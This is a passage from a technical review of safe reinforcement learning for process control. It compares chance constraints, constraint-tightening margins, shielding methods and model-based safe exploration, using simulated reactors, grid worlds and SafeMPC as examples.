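The smallest example from Schmid and colleagues has two actions. The first costs nothing and always makes the run unsafe, while the second costs 1 and makes the run safe half the time. If at least 25% of runs must be safe, a controller that minimizes the usual objective, the average cost over all runs, chooses each action half the time. Its average cost is 0.5, and exactly 25% of its runs are safe. Schmid and colleagues instead count only the cost of safe runs. A safe run costs 1 whether the controller mixes the actions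 or always takes the second, so it can take the second every time, which makes 50% of runs safe.

They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely in 60% of runs. Under the usual objective, it sometimes abandoned the delivery, and its successful runs had an average cost of 21.8. With the new objective, that average was 19.7. For the tank with ω = 0.01, the effect would be much smaller, because the controller could abandon at most one batch in a hundred.

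Schmid and colleagues prove that adding the accumulated cost to the state turns their problem into an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, and that an optimal policy for that process gives an optimal policy for the original problem. They also bound the loss of safety from replacing continuous states with a grid. But the proofs assume known transition probabilities, so they apply to planning and don't address safety during learning.

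Lu and Yi, in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (September 2026), don't assume that the probabilities are known. They require a run's total discounted cost to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − ω. For short runs, this can express a joint chance constraint. If each violation costs 1, a run has 12 steps and γ is 0.99, even a violation at the last step costs about 0.9 after discounting, so a single violation puts the run over a budget of 0.8.

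The certificate is a table of the probability of exceeding the violation budget from each state, remaining budget and time. The algorithm fills it in backwards, computing each entry from those for the next step, much as Q-learning uses the value of the next state. Suppose a run has two steps left, each with a 10% chance of a violation, and only one more violation is allowed. The run exceeds its budget only if both steps have a violation, so the entry is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The true probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm uses the worst ones consistent with the data. If that worst case is 15% per step, the entry rises to 2.25%.

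Lu and Yi place their confidence limits on the individual transitions. If these limits are right, every policy's certificate is valid, including that of a policy chosen after looking at the data. This makes it possible to choose and test a policy on the same data, even though 10 states and 4 actions allow about a million deterministic policies, not counting those that depend on time or budget.

Their theorem guarantees, with high probability, a policy that meets the chance constraint and earns nearly as much as the best policy that keeps a small margin on ω itself. A matching lower bound shows that no method in this setting can achieve this with much less data. For 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ω = 0.01, a margin of 0.005 on ω and an allowed reward shortfall of 0.5, the formula gives about 16 million samples, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes a limited number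 of possible next states and a planner that can find a nearly optimal certified policy, which may be very hard to compute.

In a simulated 14-node electricity grid with battery storage, Lu and Yi's algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples per state and action. A baseline with a constraint on expected cost returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With a million samples, its reward was still about 0.2% lower.

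The algorithm draws its samples from a simulator, which it can start in any state with any action. It tries every action in every state equally often, including actions that overheat the tank, so the guarantee can cover only the policy it returns.

Lu and Yi also offer a model-free version, which improves a policy from complete runs and then tests it on fresh ones. If the policy fails the test, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED". With ω = 0.01, the same margin of 0.005 and 99% confidence, the test needs about 424,000 runs and accepts an observed violation rate of up to 0.75%. The Clopper–Pearson bound would accept that rate after about 10,000 runs. The first policy has to meet a tightened constraint, but later policies in the optimisation have no certificate, and any of them may break the limit more often than ω allows.

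## What the margin costs in performance

A margin lowers the reward in every run, including the many runs that would have been safe without it. In tests on two simulated reactors, it reduced the amount of product by about 2% to 22%.

### Two reactors with and without a margin

Pan and colleagues' bioreactor has limits on nitrate and on the ratio of product to biomass. Its starting concentrations and three growth parameters vary only a little from batch to batch. Each parameter's variance is 10% of its mean, which for these parameters gives a standard deviation of about 2% of the mean.

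Their second process is a semi-batch reactor, which the controller fills while the reactions are running. One reaction turns the feed A into B and releases heat, and another turns B into the product C and absorbs heat. Every 24 minutes for four hours, the controller sets the inflow of A and the temperature of a cooling jacket. The reactor's contents must stay below 420 K and 800 L. Three parameters vary between runs. If the paper again states variances, the parameters' standard deviations are about 8%, 16% and 2% of their means, so this process is less predictable than the bioreactor. Pan and colleagues loosened ω from 0.01 to 0.1 for this reactor because they found its constraints harder to satisfy.

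*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* measured how much the margin reduced performance on the same bioreactor, using its policy-gradient method, which retrains the policy for each margin. One test used the process equations, and the other used a model learned from eight batches.

| Process and method | ω | Runs that broke a limit, without and with margin | Product, without and with margin | Loss |
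|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioreactor, constrained Q-learning | 0.01 | 82%, 1% | 0.169, 0.166 g/L | 1.8% |
| Semi-batch reactor, constrained Q-learning | 0.1 | 44%, 9% | 680, 532 mol | 22% |
| Bioreactor, policy gradient, known equations | 0.01 | 49%, 0% | 0.167, 0.163 g/L | 2.4% |
| Bioreactor, policy gradient, learned model | 0.05 | 76%, 3% | 0.171, 0.153 g/L | 10.5% |

The margin reduced performance about four times as much with the learned model, even though the target was less strict. This is probably because the policy had to allow for errors in the model as well as variation between batches. But the two experiments also differed in their disturbances, measurement noise and penalties for violations, so the learned model may not explain the whole difference.

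These losses are measured against controllers that often broke the limits, and some of the 680 mol came from overheated batches. If a batch that breaks a limit is worthless, and such batches yield as much as the others on average, the semi-batch reactor produces 381 mol of usable product per batch without a margin and 484 mol with one. The margin is worth using if a violation destroys at least 59% of a batch's value in this reactor, or at least 2% in the Q-learning bioreactor.

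The evidence is thin. All four comparisons come from two simulated processes, and three use the same bioreactor. Neither paper reports results from repeated training runs, so a 2% difference could be partly due to chance in training. Rounding alone could put the loss in the first row anywhere from 1.2% to 2.4%.

### Why the semi-batch reactor pays more

A margin costs nothing if the best policy stays well below the limit anyway. If the heated tank earned most at a peak of 405 K, a 9.3 K margin below its 420 K limit would leave the best policy unchanged. When the best policy does press against the limit, the loss is roughly

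reward lost per kelvin × standard deviations required by ω × size of one standard deviation

In the bioreactor, the reward falls slowly as the controller moves away from the nitrate limit. Growth is proportional to N/(N + 393), where N is the nitrate concentration in mg/L, so the organisms benefit less and less from extra nitrate. Lowering the concentration by 5%, from 800 to 760 mg/L, slows growth by only 1.7%. The outcomes also vary little, so a small margin is enough.

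The semi-batch reactor probably loses more per kelvin of margin, because chemical reactions usually slow down sharply at lower temperatures. The reward is the concentration of C times the volume, so leaving 1% of the permitted volume unused loses about 1% of the product if the concentration stays the same. Some of that loss was unnecessary, because the controller already met the volume limit often enough without a margin.

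A stricter ω would have reduced performance further. If the peak temperature is normally distributed and the loss is proportional to the distance from the limit, cutting violations from 9% to 1% would raise the loss from 22% to about 40%. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows why the two reactors' losses aren't directly comparable.

### The price of ω in kelvin

In the heated tank, the peak temperature has a standard deviation of 4 K. Suppose each kelvin of margin costs 1% of the product. The last column shows the margin the tank would need if a valve also stuck in one batch in a hundred and made that batch 20 K hotter:

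| ω | Margin | Product lost | Margin with the faulty valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.1 K | 5.1% | 5 K |
| 0.01 | 9.3 K | 9.3% | 13 K |
| 0.001 | 12.4 K | 12.4% | 25 K |

Making ω a hundred times smaller increases the margin by a factor of only about 2.4 without the fault, but almost fivefold with it. At ω = 0.1, the margin doesn't have to cover the batches in which the valve sticks, but at ω = 0.001 it has to cover most of them. Repairing the valve is then likely to be cheaper than running every batch 25 K cooler.

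Reducing the ordinary variation also helps. If better temperature control halved the standard deviation to 2 K, the tank without the fault would need a margin of only 6.2 K for ω = 0.001, less than it now needs for ω = 0.01.

### Margins that are larger than necessary

The margins in the second column are the smallest that meet the requirement. Margins used in practice are often larger, and each way of reducing them carries its own risk.

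A constant margin must be large enough for the least predictable step, so it wastes reward at the others. If the tank's temperature varies by 1 K early in the batch and by 4 K at the end, a constant 9.3 K margin is about 7 K too large at the start. The policy-gradient method gives each step its own margin, but it takes the margins' relative sizes from a policy trained without a margin, and these may be wrong for the final policy.

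Kandel and Moura use one margin for all states and actions, which they call conservative. For future work, they suggest training another function to predict the TD error of each state and action, then applying the Wasserstein method only to the errors that remain. This would allow small margins where the predictions are good. However, the new function could underestimate the error where there are few data, which is where the margin is most needed.

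Splitting a joint constraint with Boole's inequality can also make the margin larger than necessary. Suppose a run has 24 conditions, each with a spread of 4 K, and ω is 0.01. Allowing each condition a 24th of ω requires a margin of 13.4 K. If all the failures occur in the same runs, 9.3 K would be enough, so the split adds about 4 K. If the failures are independent, the exact margin is also 13.4 K to one decimal place, so the split adds almost nothing. A designer can avoid the excess by counting the simulated runs in which any condition fails, but the result then depends on whether failures overlap on the plant as they do in the simulator.

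ω doesn't have to be split equally between the limits either. With two limits and ω = 0.01, assigning 0.009 to temperature and 0.001 to volume reduces the tank's temperature margin from 10.3 to 9.5 K. The volume margin rises from 2.6 to 3.1 standard deviations, which reduces performance only slightly if the volume hardly varies.

Margins for worst-case distributions can be much larger still, such as the 55 standard deviations in the lutein study. In *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023) instead learn the margin from a controller's record of violations. A Gaussian process estimates how often the limits hold with each margin, and the algorithm chooses the smallest margin that reaches the target rate.

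The tests used a simulated voltage converter, with targets of keeping between 60% and 99% of time steps within the limit. The learned margins met every target to within one percentage point, at a lower average cost than three existing methods. The advantage was largest over two methods that used Chebyshev inequalities, when the disturbances were uniformly distributed. With normally distributed disturbances, one of the existing methods did about as well because its margins already fitted that distribution closely.

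Learning the margin this way takes a lot of data. Capone and colleagues used 150 rounds of at least 5,000 steps each, or at least 750,000 in total. They warn that the algorithm may try margins that cause many violations for a while, and suggest allowing only large margins at first and smaller ones later.

More data can also reduce the part of the margin that covers errors in the model. Suppose the tank's 4 K standard deviation combines 2.4 K of variation between batches with 3.2 K of uncertainty about the model (the squares add because the two are independent). If four times as much data halves the model uncertainty, the margin for ω = 0.01 falls from 9.3 to 6.7 K. No amount of data can reduce it below 5.6 K, because the batches would still vary.

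For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) proves that a learner can satisfy chance constraints at every step while its regret over T steps grows only as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per step therefore falls about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in data. Reactors are nonlinear, and their data may come mostly from cautious operation far from the limits. A model can be very accurate there but wrong at the hotter settings that a smaller margin would allow.

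### When no action passes the tightened test

If the margin is too large, every available action may fail the tightened test. A disturbance can cause this even when the margin is reasonable. Suppose the tank has a real limit of 420 K and a margin of 9.3 K, so its tightened limit is 410.7 K. If a disturbance heats the tank to 415 K, it is still 5 K below the real limit, but every action fails the test because the tank is already above the tightened limit.

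Pan and colleagues' controller then usually takes the action with the smallest weighted excess. But once the controller has passed a limit, even a tightened one, the oracle value doesn't favor a quick return. At 415 K, cooling the tank and holding its temperature both have an oracle value of −5, so the controller chooses between them by Q-value. If hotter batches earn more, it stays at 415 K, where the next disturbance may take it over the real limit. If the maximum started at the next step instead, the oracle value would favor cooling the tank.

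If the controller can't meet two tightened limits at once, the penalty weights determine which one it exceeds. With equal weights in the semi-batch reactor, 1 K of excess temperature counts as much as 1 L of excess volume. A designer who considers overheating more dangerous should give temperature a larger weight.

Kandel and Moura's algorithm also takes the action with the smallest constraint value, but their constraint function adds up future excesses. Cooling the tank quickly gives a smaller sum than holding it at 415 K, so this controller favors cooling. However, the algorithm treats the action with the smallest constraint value as the only feasible one, even when exploring. If the margin stays too large, the learner may keep repeating a cautious action and collect little new data.

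The policy-gradient method runs no test when it acts, because its network always produces an action. The policy may exceed the tightened limits whenever the extra reward outweighs the training penalty, even if a permitted action exists. The search for the margin has to compensate for this.

Triple-Q also always has an action available, because it only weighs reward against safety. But Wei and colleagues' margin has to fit within the slack the constraint leaves. If the tank must average nine good steps out of ten, a margin of 1.5 would require 10.5 good steps out of ten, which is impossible. The queue then keeps growing, and the reward has less and less influence on which action is chosen.

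When Capone and colleagues' MPC controller can't find a plan that meets its limits, it relaxes them for the first few steps, and for no more steps than necessary. The algorithm counts violations in these cases when it chooses the margin, so the tuning also accounts for the fallback. It makes sense for the other methods to do the same, because a controller's real violation rate includes violations that happen when no action passes the constraint check.

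### Choosing ω

Both reactor studies fixed ω and then reported the cost at that one value. A designer learns more by measuring the cost of several values first:

1. Decide the largest ω that the consequences of a violation allow. If a violation could injure someone, extra product is no reason to exceed this value.
2. Train several controllers from different random starting points, and choose a range of margins from zero to clearly too large.
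3. Simulate every controller with every margin, using the same disturbances each time. Record the average reward, the share of runs that break any limit and how often no action passes the tightened test. Methods that build the margin into training need a new policy for each margin.
4. Plot reward against violation probability, with a confidence interval for each probability and the spread of rewards between training runs.
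5. Fix ω, choose the margin and test the finished controller on fresh runs.

Capone and colleagues' experiment is a useful model for the plot because they measured both cost and constraint satisfaction at several risk levels. But they ran only one long simulation for each setting, so their results don't show how much the learned margins would vary between runs.

The error bars matter because, with 400 runs per point, a margin with a measured violation rate of 11% might be just as safe as one with 9%.

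If a violation only costs money, the designer can also calculate the best ω. In the tank without the faulty valve, suppose each kelvin of margin costs 1% of a batch's value. If a violation costs as much as one batch, the margin with the lowest total expected cost is 8.6 K, which gives ω = 0.016. If a violation costs ten batches, because the operator has to stop and clean the reactor, the best margin is 12.1 K and ω is 0.0012. If it costs a hundred batches, the best margin is 14.9 K and ω is 0.0001.

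The designer should choose ω before the final test. Otherwise, they may be tempted to relax the requirement from 1% to 2% because the controller passed at 2%, and the test can then no longer reject a controller that is too dangerous.

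## Comparison with shielding

A learned margin depends on data about the learner's mistakes, so it is least reliable at the start of training. A shield is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the system carries them out. It relies on a model of the system, and if that model is correct, the shield protects the learner starting with the first step.

### A game solved in advance

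Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain how to build a shield for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The controller learns how to save energy while the shield enforces these rules. Building the shield takes four steps:

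1. The designer writes the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. For example, "always (level > 0)" means that the tank never runs dry.
2. The designer supplies an abstract model of the tank. It lists everything that could happen next, such as any inflow between 1 and 2 litres, but needs no probabilities.
3. A computer combines the rules and the model into a game in which the environment picks the flows and the controller picks the valve position. It removes every state that breaks a rule, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
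4. For each remaining state, the shield stores the actions that keep the game within the remaining states, whatever the environment does.

The game for this tank has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second. The shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres, because an open valve could add 6 litres before it may close again. The 7-litre margin below the tank's capacity comes from the worst case in the model, not from observed errors. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow, and the shield's table would stay the same however often that happened.

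### Shields that accept some risk

Some shields block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In the heated tank, they would block every action, because the normally distributed disturbances could in principle push any batch over 420 K. Probabilistic shields use the probabilities of the next states to block only actions whose risk is too high.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) defines an action's risk as the lowest probability of a violation that the controller can still achieve after taking it. The shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no more than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always permits at least one action, whereas an absolute limit on risk may block every action. But if the safest action has no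 risk, the shield blocks even an action with a one-in-a-million risk. And if the safest action has a 50% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits an action that is certain to lead to a violation.

A test of the shield on Pac-Man used a model of the ghosts learned from observation. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, it raised the share only from 1% to 7%, because its lookahead was limited to ten steps and the ghosts could surround Pac-Man over a longer period.

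*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) shows how much the lookahead can matter. In one test, the controller chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, and in none with a lookahead of 100 steps.

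Small risks can add up over a run, even with a long lookahead, because Brorholt and colleagues' shield permits a 5% risk by default and does not account for the risks the controller has already taken.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit and also permit every policy that meets it. Suppose half of all batches start warm and half start cool, and the controller can take a profitable shortcut that always overheats the batch. With a risk limit of ω = 0.5, it may take the shortcut in all warm batches or in all cool ones, but not in both. When the controller tries the shortcut in a warm batch, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the controller would do in a cool batch, which the shield can't observe.

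Heck and colleagues' remedy is a shield that starts by permitting only the safest actions and adds other choices from past episodes. Before adding a choice, the algorithm checks that even the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit still meets ω. The shield is safe throughout, but it blocks each new choice the first time and permits it no earlier than the next episode. They prove that updating the shield within an episode can permit an unsafe policy, even if each version of the shield is safe. A margin that shrinks during a run could fail in the same way.

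### One step beside a pit

A robot on a grid stands in row 1, beside a pit in row 0, and its goal is one cell east. Moving east succeeds 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time the robot slips into the pit. Moving north is always safe but makes the route longer. The edge of the pit is half a cell from the centre of row 1, so the constraint value is −0.5 in row 1 and +0.5 in the pit. A constraint function that has learned the average worst value predicts 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4 for the move east.

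| Method | Result for the move east | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that accepts no risk | A fall is possible | Block |
| Shield that accepts a 5% risk | 10% risk | Block |
| Shield that accepts a 15% risk | 10% risk | Permit |
| Constraint function, no margin | −0.4 | Permit |
| Constraint function, margin of 0.5 | −0.4 + 0.5 = +0.1 | Block |

The margin of 0.5 gives the same decision as the two stricter shields, but a distance doesn't correspond to a fixed risk. If the robot slipped only 1% of the time, the prediction would be −0.49. The margin would still block the move, while the shield that accepts a 5% risk would permit it.

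In the first episode, the constraint function is untrained and might predict −1.2, so even with the margin it would permit the move. The robot may have to fall into the pit several times before the prediction improves. A shield with the correct slip probability blocks the move from the start. But if the shield's model wrongly gives a slip probability of zero, the shield permits the move in every episode, whereas the constraint function eventually learns from the falls.

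### What each method needs and what it delivers

| | Shield with a known model | Margin tuned after training | Margin learned during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | Rules and a model of the dynamics | A simulator | Measurable limits; some methods also need safe starting data |
| Is the first real episode protected? | Yes, if the model is right | Yes, if the simulator is right | Not in Kandel and Moura's Q-learning |
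| Guarantee | No violations, or a limited risk from each state | A probability per run, in simulation | Usually an error rate over many steps |
| Continuous states | Only after simplification | Yes | Yes |
| Computing | Seconds to hours before learning | Training, then thousands of simulated runs | A small calculation at each update |
| Lost reward | Profitable actions that the model can't clear | About 2% to 22% in the reactor tests | Highest early on, if the margin later shrinks |

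A shield's model can be much smaller than a training simulator because it only has to cover the safety rules, while the simulator also has to predict the reward. Jansen and colleagues' safety model of one Pac-Man maze had about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game, because it left out which dots Pac-Man had eaten. They still had to split it into pieces of about a million states, and the largest maze took five and a half hours of computing.

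Shielding is harder for continuous systems. Dividing each of the three concentrations in Pan and colleagues' bioreactor into 100 levels gives a million states, which is manageable, but adding the three uncertain growth parameters at 100 levels each gives 10¹² states. A coarser grid has fewer states but makes the shield more cautious, because the model has to allow for everything that could happen from any point within a cell.

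A rough description of the environment is sometimes enough to build a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues built one for a simulated car in two seconds, using a description that included only which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. The car moves 3 pixels and can turn up to 7.5 degrees per step, so it needs about 23 pixels to turn away from a wall straight ahead. The 60-pixel threshold therefore includes a generous margin, chosen by hand. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the experiment.

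### Which action gets the credit

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice. Q-learning then maximizes only over permitted actions when computing its target, as in Kalweit and colleagues' method. The usual convergence results still apply, provided the learner also observes any information the shield stores, such as how long the valve has been open.

Alternatively, the shield can act after the learner chooses an action, replacing it if it is unsafe. The learner then updates the Q-value of the action carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat a proposed action that was replaced. It can receive a penalty or the same reward as its replacement.

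Suppose the robot beside the pit proposes to move east, the shield sends it north instead, and the detour is worth 6. If the learner credits both actions, it values each at 6. This does no harm while the shield is running, but if the designer removes the shield, the robot may step east and fall. Penalizing east instead lowers its value but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training, whichever method they use.

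The penalty can also reduce performance. In one grid test of shielding, the robot had to avoid a moving opponent, and only one version found the best path. In that version, the learner ranked three actions and the shield carried out the first safe one, without penalising the others. Ranking also speeds up learning, because a single step can update up to four Q-values.

A shield would also prevent the violations that Pan and colleagues' constraint networks need as training examples. A designer who wants to remove the shield later would have to get those examples from a simulator.

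### A margin inside the shield

Brorholt and colleagues combine a shield with estimates that improve during Q-learning. The states that can follow each action are known, but their probabilities are not, so the method estimates a range for each probability. A robust shield uses the most dangerous values in these ranges.

Suppose the shield for the robot beside the pit allows a risk of up to 15%, and the learner has slipped ten times in 100 moves. The estimated risk is 10%, but the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is about 16%, so the shield blocks the move. With 100 slips in 1,000 moves, the bound falls to about 12% and the shield allows it. The gap between the estimate and the bound is a margin on the risk, and it shrinks with more data.

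Once the shield blocks an action, the learner gets no more data on it, so the margin can't shrink. Brorholt and colleagues solve this by letting exploratory actions bypass the shield. With ε = 0.05, a 100-step episode has a 99% chance of containing at least one unshielded action. In most of their five test environments, the adaptive shield still had about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities.

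The lack of knowledge can be expensive. In one environment, the controller earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. These are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Shield | Reward of final policy | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one with the true probabilities, but its policy received less than half the reward. Doubling its lookahead from 100 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes to 1.5% but also lowered the reward to 1.24.

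Extra caution doesn't always make the controller safer. In an aircraft test, the first route the controller found seemed safer than routes it had hardly explored, because their ranges were wider. The robust shield kept the aircraft on this first route, and about 8% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. Margins that grow where a model is uncertain, like those of Mowbray and colleagues, could have the same effect.

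A shield can also apply the margin to the predicted distance from a hazard. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* for robots whose friction or mass may change without warning. They first train a set of neural networks, called basis functions, whose weighted sum predicts the next state. When conditions change, the algorithm quickly fits new weights to recent observations, without retraining the policy.

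The shield then samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each and discards those that would bring the agent too close to a hazard. Like Adaptive Conformal Filtering, it uses conformal prediction to set the safety margin.

In simulated robot tests, including some with conditions outside the training range, this method balanced reward and safety better than the alternatives and added little computing time. Its theorem bounds the average cost per step in terms of the model's prediction error, so it doesn't limit the probability of an unsafe run. The bound is useful only if the basis functions can represent the new conditions accurately.

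### A backup policy that learns

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once. The task policy learns to earn reward, and the backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking a safety rule. At each step, the shield calculates the risk of breaking a rule if the agent takes the task policy's action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the run. If this risk is below the step's budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

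The step budgets add up to at most ω, which addresses the problem of many small risks. With ω = 0.01 and ten steps, each step could have a budget of 0.001. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the whole run is then safe with probability at least 1 − ω, whatever the task policy does, if the backup policy's risk from every starting state is below ω and the shield calculates the risks correctly.

The proof has a gap because it doesn't count the risk incurred while the backup policy acts. Suppose ω is 1%, split evenly over ten steps. Starting a reactor carries an unavoidable 0.9% risk, and the backup policy carries no risk afterwards. The first step exceeds its 0.1% budget, so the backup policy handles it. If the task policy then uses almost all of its budget at each of the other nine steps, the total risk is about 1.8%. In general, the total can approach 2ω. The designer can restore the guarantee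 by making the backup policy's initial risk and the step budgets add up to at most ω.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they calculate the risk:

- **Exact:** the designer supplies the true transition probabilities, and the protection starts at the first step.
- **Model-based:** the algorithm estimates the probabilities from data. Its guarantee applies only after enough visits to every combination of state and action, including the dangerous ones.
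- **Model-free:** the algorithm learns the risks directly, much as Q-learning learns rewards. The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited learning.

For a tank with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and with ω = ν = 0.01, the formula for the model-based guarantee requires about 8 billion visits to each of the 40 state-action pairs, ignoring constants. In practice, only the exact mode can guarantee safety early in training.

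The task policy assigns a value of zero to every action the shield rejects. This keeps the learner from repeatedly proposing high-reward but forbidden actions, as happens in Recovery RL, an earlier method that treats the proposed action as if the system had carried it out. But assigning zero works only if rewards are never negative. If every step has a reward of −1 and the best permitted route has a value of −5, the learner will prefer a forbidden action, because its value is zero. Adding a constant to every reward can fix this in runs of fixed length, but if runs vary in length, it can also change which policy is best.

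Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, another method that knows the transition probabilities:

| Environment | Required safety | RECREG: safety, reward | ProbShield: safety, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 99.0%, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 97.8%, 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 98.5%, 19.0 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%, 0.995 | 99.3%, 0.966 |

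RECREG earned higher rewards than ProbShield in all four environments. Each method missed the required safety level once, but by less than the experimental error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower rewards to its more complicated set of actions, since each action must also specify how to divide the remaining risk among the possible next states.

In a wider comparison, the two modes that learn the risks reached the required safety in almost every environment, while other methods' results varied more. But these figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of training, so they don't show how many violations happened earlier, when the risk estimates were least accurate.

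### Learning only from safe behaviour

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids unsafe exploration by leaving all exploration to an existing policy. This behaviour policy can follow hand-written rules or imitate a conventional controller. It doesn't have to perform well, but its actions must vary, and it must stay within a set of safe states. In the offline version, the learner trains only on records of safe operation.

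A learner with only safe data has no evidence that other actions are dangerous, and its network may overrate them. Lim and colleagues therefore replace the usual target with

r + γλ ln Σ π(a′|s′) exp(Q(s′, a′)/λ)

where π(a′|s′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a′ in the next state, slightly smoothed so that it is never zero. The sum runs over all actions, and a larger λ keeps the learner closer to the behaviour policy.

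Suppose the next state has a familiar action with a Q-value of 5 and an untried one whose Q-value the network wrongly estimates at 8. Their smoothed probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Ordinary Q-learning would use the larger value, 8. With λ = 1, the new formula gives ln(0.99e⁵ + 0.01e⁸), or about 5.2, so the error has much less influence.

However, the formula discourages unfamiliar actions but doesn't block them. The final policy chooses each action with probability proportional to π(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ). In the example, it would take the untried action about 17% of the time. If that action is unsafe, the final policy is far more dangerous than the policy that collected its data.

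Lim and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated tasks. In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning with the same behaviour policy. In CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a cart, it reached the best performance possible with discrete actions, even though the behaviour policy was suboptimal. Most of the other methods failed or were unstable.

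It did less well with continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from recorded data. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned behaviour policy. They also acknowledge that such a policy might leave the safe set if it controlled the system, so they use it only for offline learning.

The safety of training therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the behaviour policy stays within the safe set. This could suit a chemical plant with years of records from a reliable controller. But a cautious controller's records contain little information about operating close to the limits, where the plant is more profitable.

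## Comparison with model-based safe learning

A learner has to leave familiar conditions at some point to get a higher reward than a cautious controller. Model-based safe learning allows this only when the learner can use a model of the plant, with error bounds, to show that it can return safely.

### A guaranteed way back

The learner fits a model to its data and calculates how far the predictions could be from the truth. Every model within those bounds counts as plausible, and the learner may use only policies that would be safe under all of them. As data arrive, the bounds narrow, so fewer models remain plausible and the learner may use more policies.

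Suppose an existing controller can keep the heated tank within its 420 K limit whenever the tank starts in the safe region, at 405 K or below. The tank is at 400 K, and the learner evaluates a plan to heat it for one step and then cool it for one step. With few data, the model predicts 411 ± 6 K after heating and 401 ± 8 K after cooling. The tank would stay below 420 K, but it could end at 409 K, from which the existing controller is not guaranteed to keep it within the limit. The learner therefore rejects the plan. When additional data have reduced the possible errors to 2 K and 3 K, the tank can end at 404 K at most, so the learner may try the plan. It then collects data at around 411 K, which may later allow a hotter plan.

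Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, built this scheme into an MPC algorithm called SafeMPC. They write the plant as

next state = h(s, a) + g(s, a)

where h is a rough model that the designer supplies and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process learns g and gives each prediction a standard deviation σ. If g is smooth enough, the true error stays within βσ of the prediction for all states and actions, at all times, with probability at least 1 − ω. At each step, SafeMPC applies three rules:

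1. Search for a plan of T steps that stays within the limits and ends in the safe region, even with the largest plausible errors.
2. If the search succeeds, carry out the plan's first action and store the rest.
3. If it fails, carry out the next action of the stored plan. When that plan runs out, hand over to the backup controller.

Under SafeMPC, the system starts in the safe region and leaves it only with a plan for returning. If a later search for a new plan fails, the system can still follow the old one. SafeMPC therefore always has a safe action available as long as the error bounds hold, whereas in Pan and colleagues' controller every action may fail the test.

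The plan has to allow for errors that grow with every step. In one dimension, with a linear rough model, the half-width w of the predicted range follows

w ← (A + L) w + βσ

Here A is the factor by which the rough model multiplies a deviation from one step to the next, and L limits how quickly the unknown error can change between neighbouring states. With A = 1, L = 0.2 and βσ = 1 K, the half-width is 1 K after one step, 3.6 K after three and 7.4 K after five. The predicted temperature must stay at least this half-width below the limit, so the margin is larger for later steps. SafeMPC also plans feedback corrections, which counteract deviations as they appear. If these halve A, the half-width after five steps is about 2.8 K.

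Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright while the controller learned its dynamics. The motor was too weak to recover the pendulum beyond a certain angle. The controller started with 25 measurements from the safe region and a rough model that underestimated the mass and ignored friction. With one-step plans, it could go only one step outside that region and soon learned little more. It gathered the most information with four-step plans. With five steps, the range of predicted states grew so large that the controller became too cautious. These results measure how much information the controller gathered, not how often the pendulum fell.

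The experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because Koller and colleagues set β to 2 instead of using their formula,

β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/ω))

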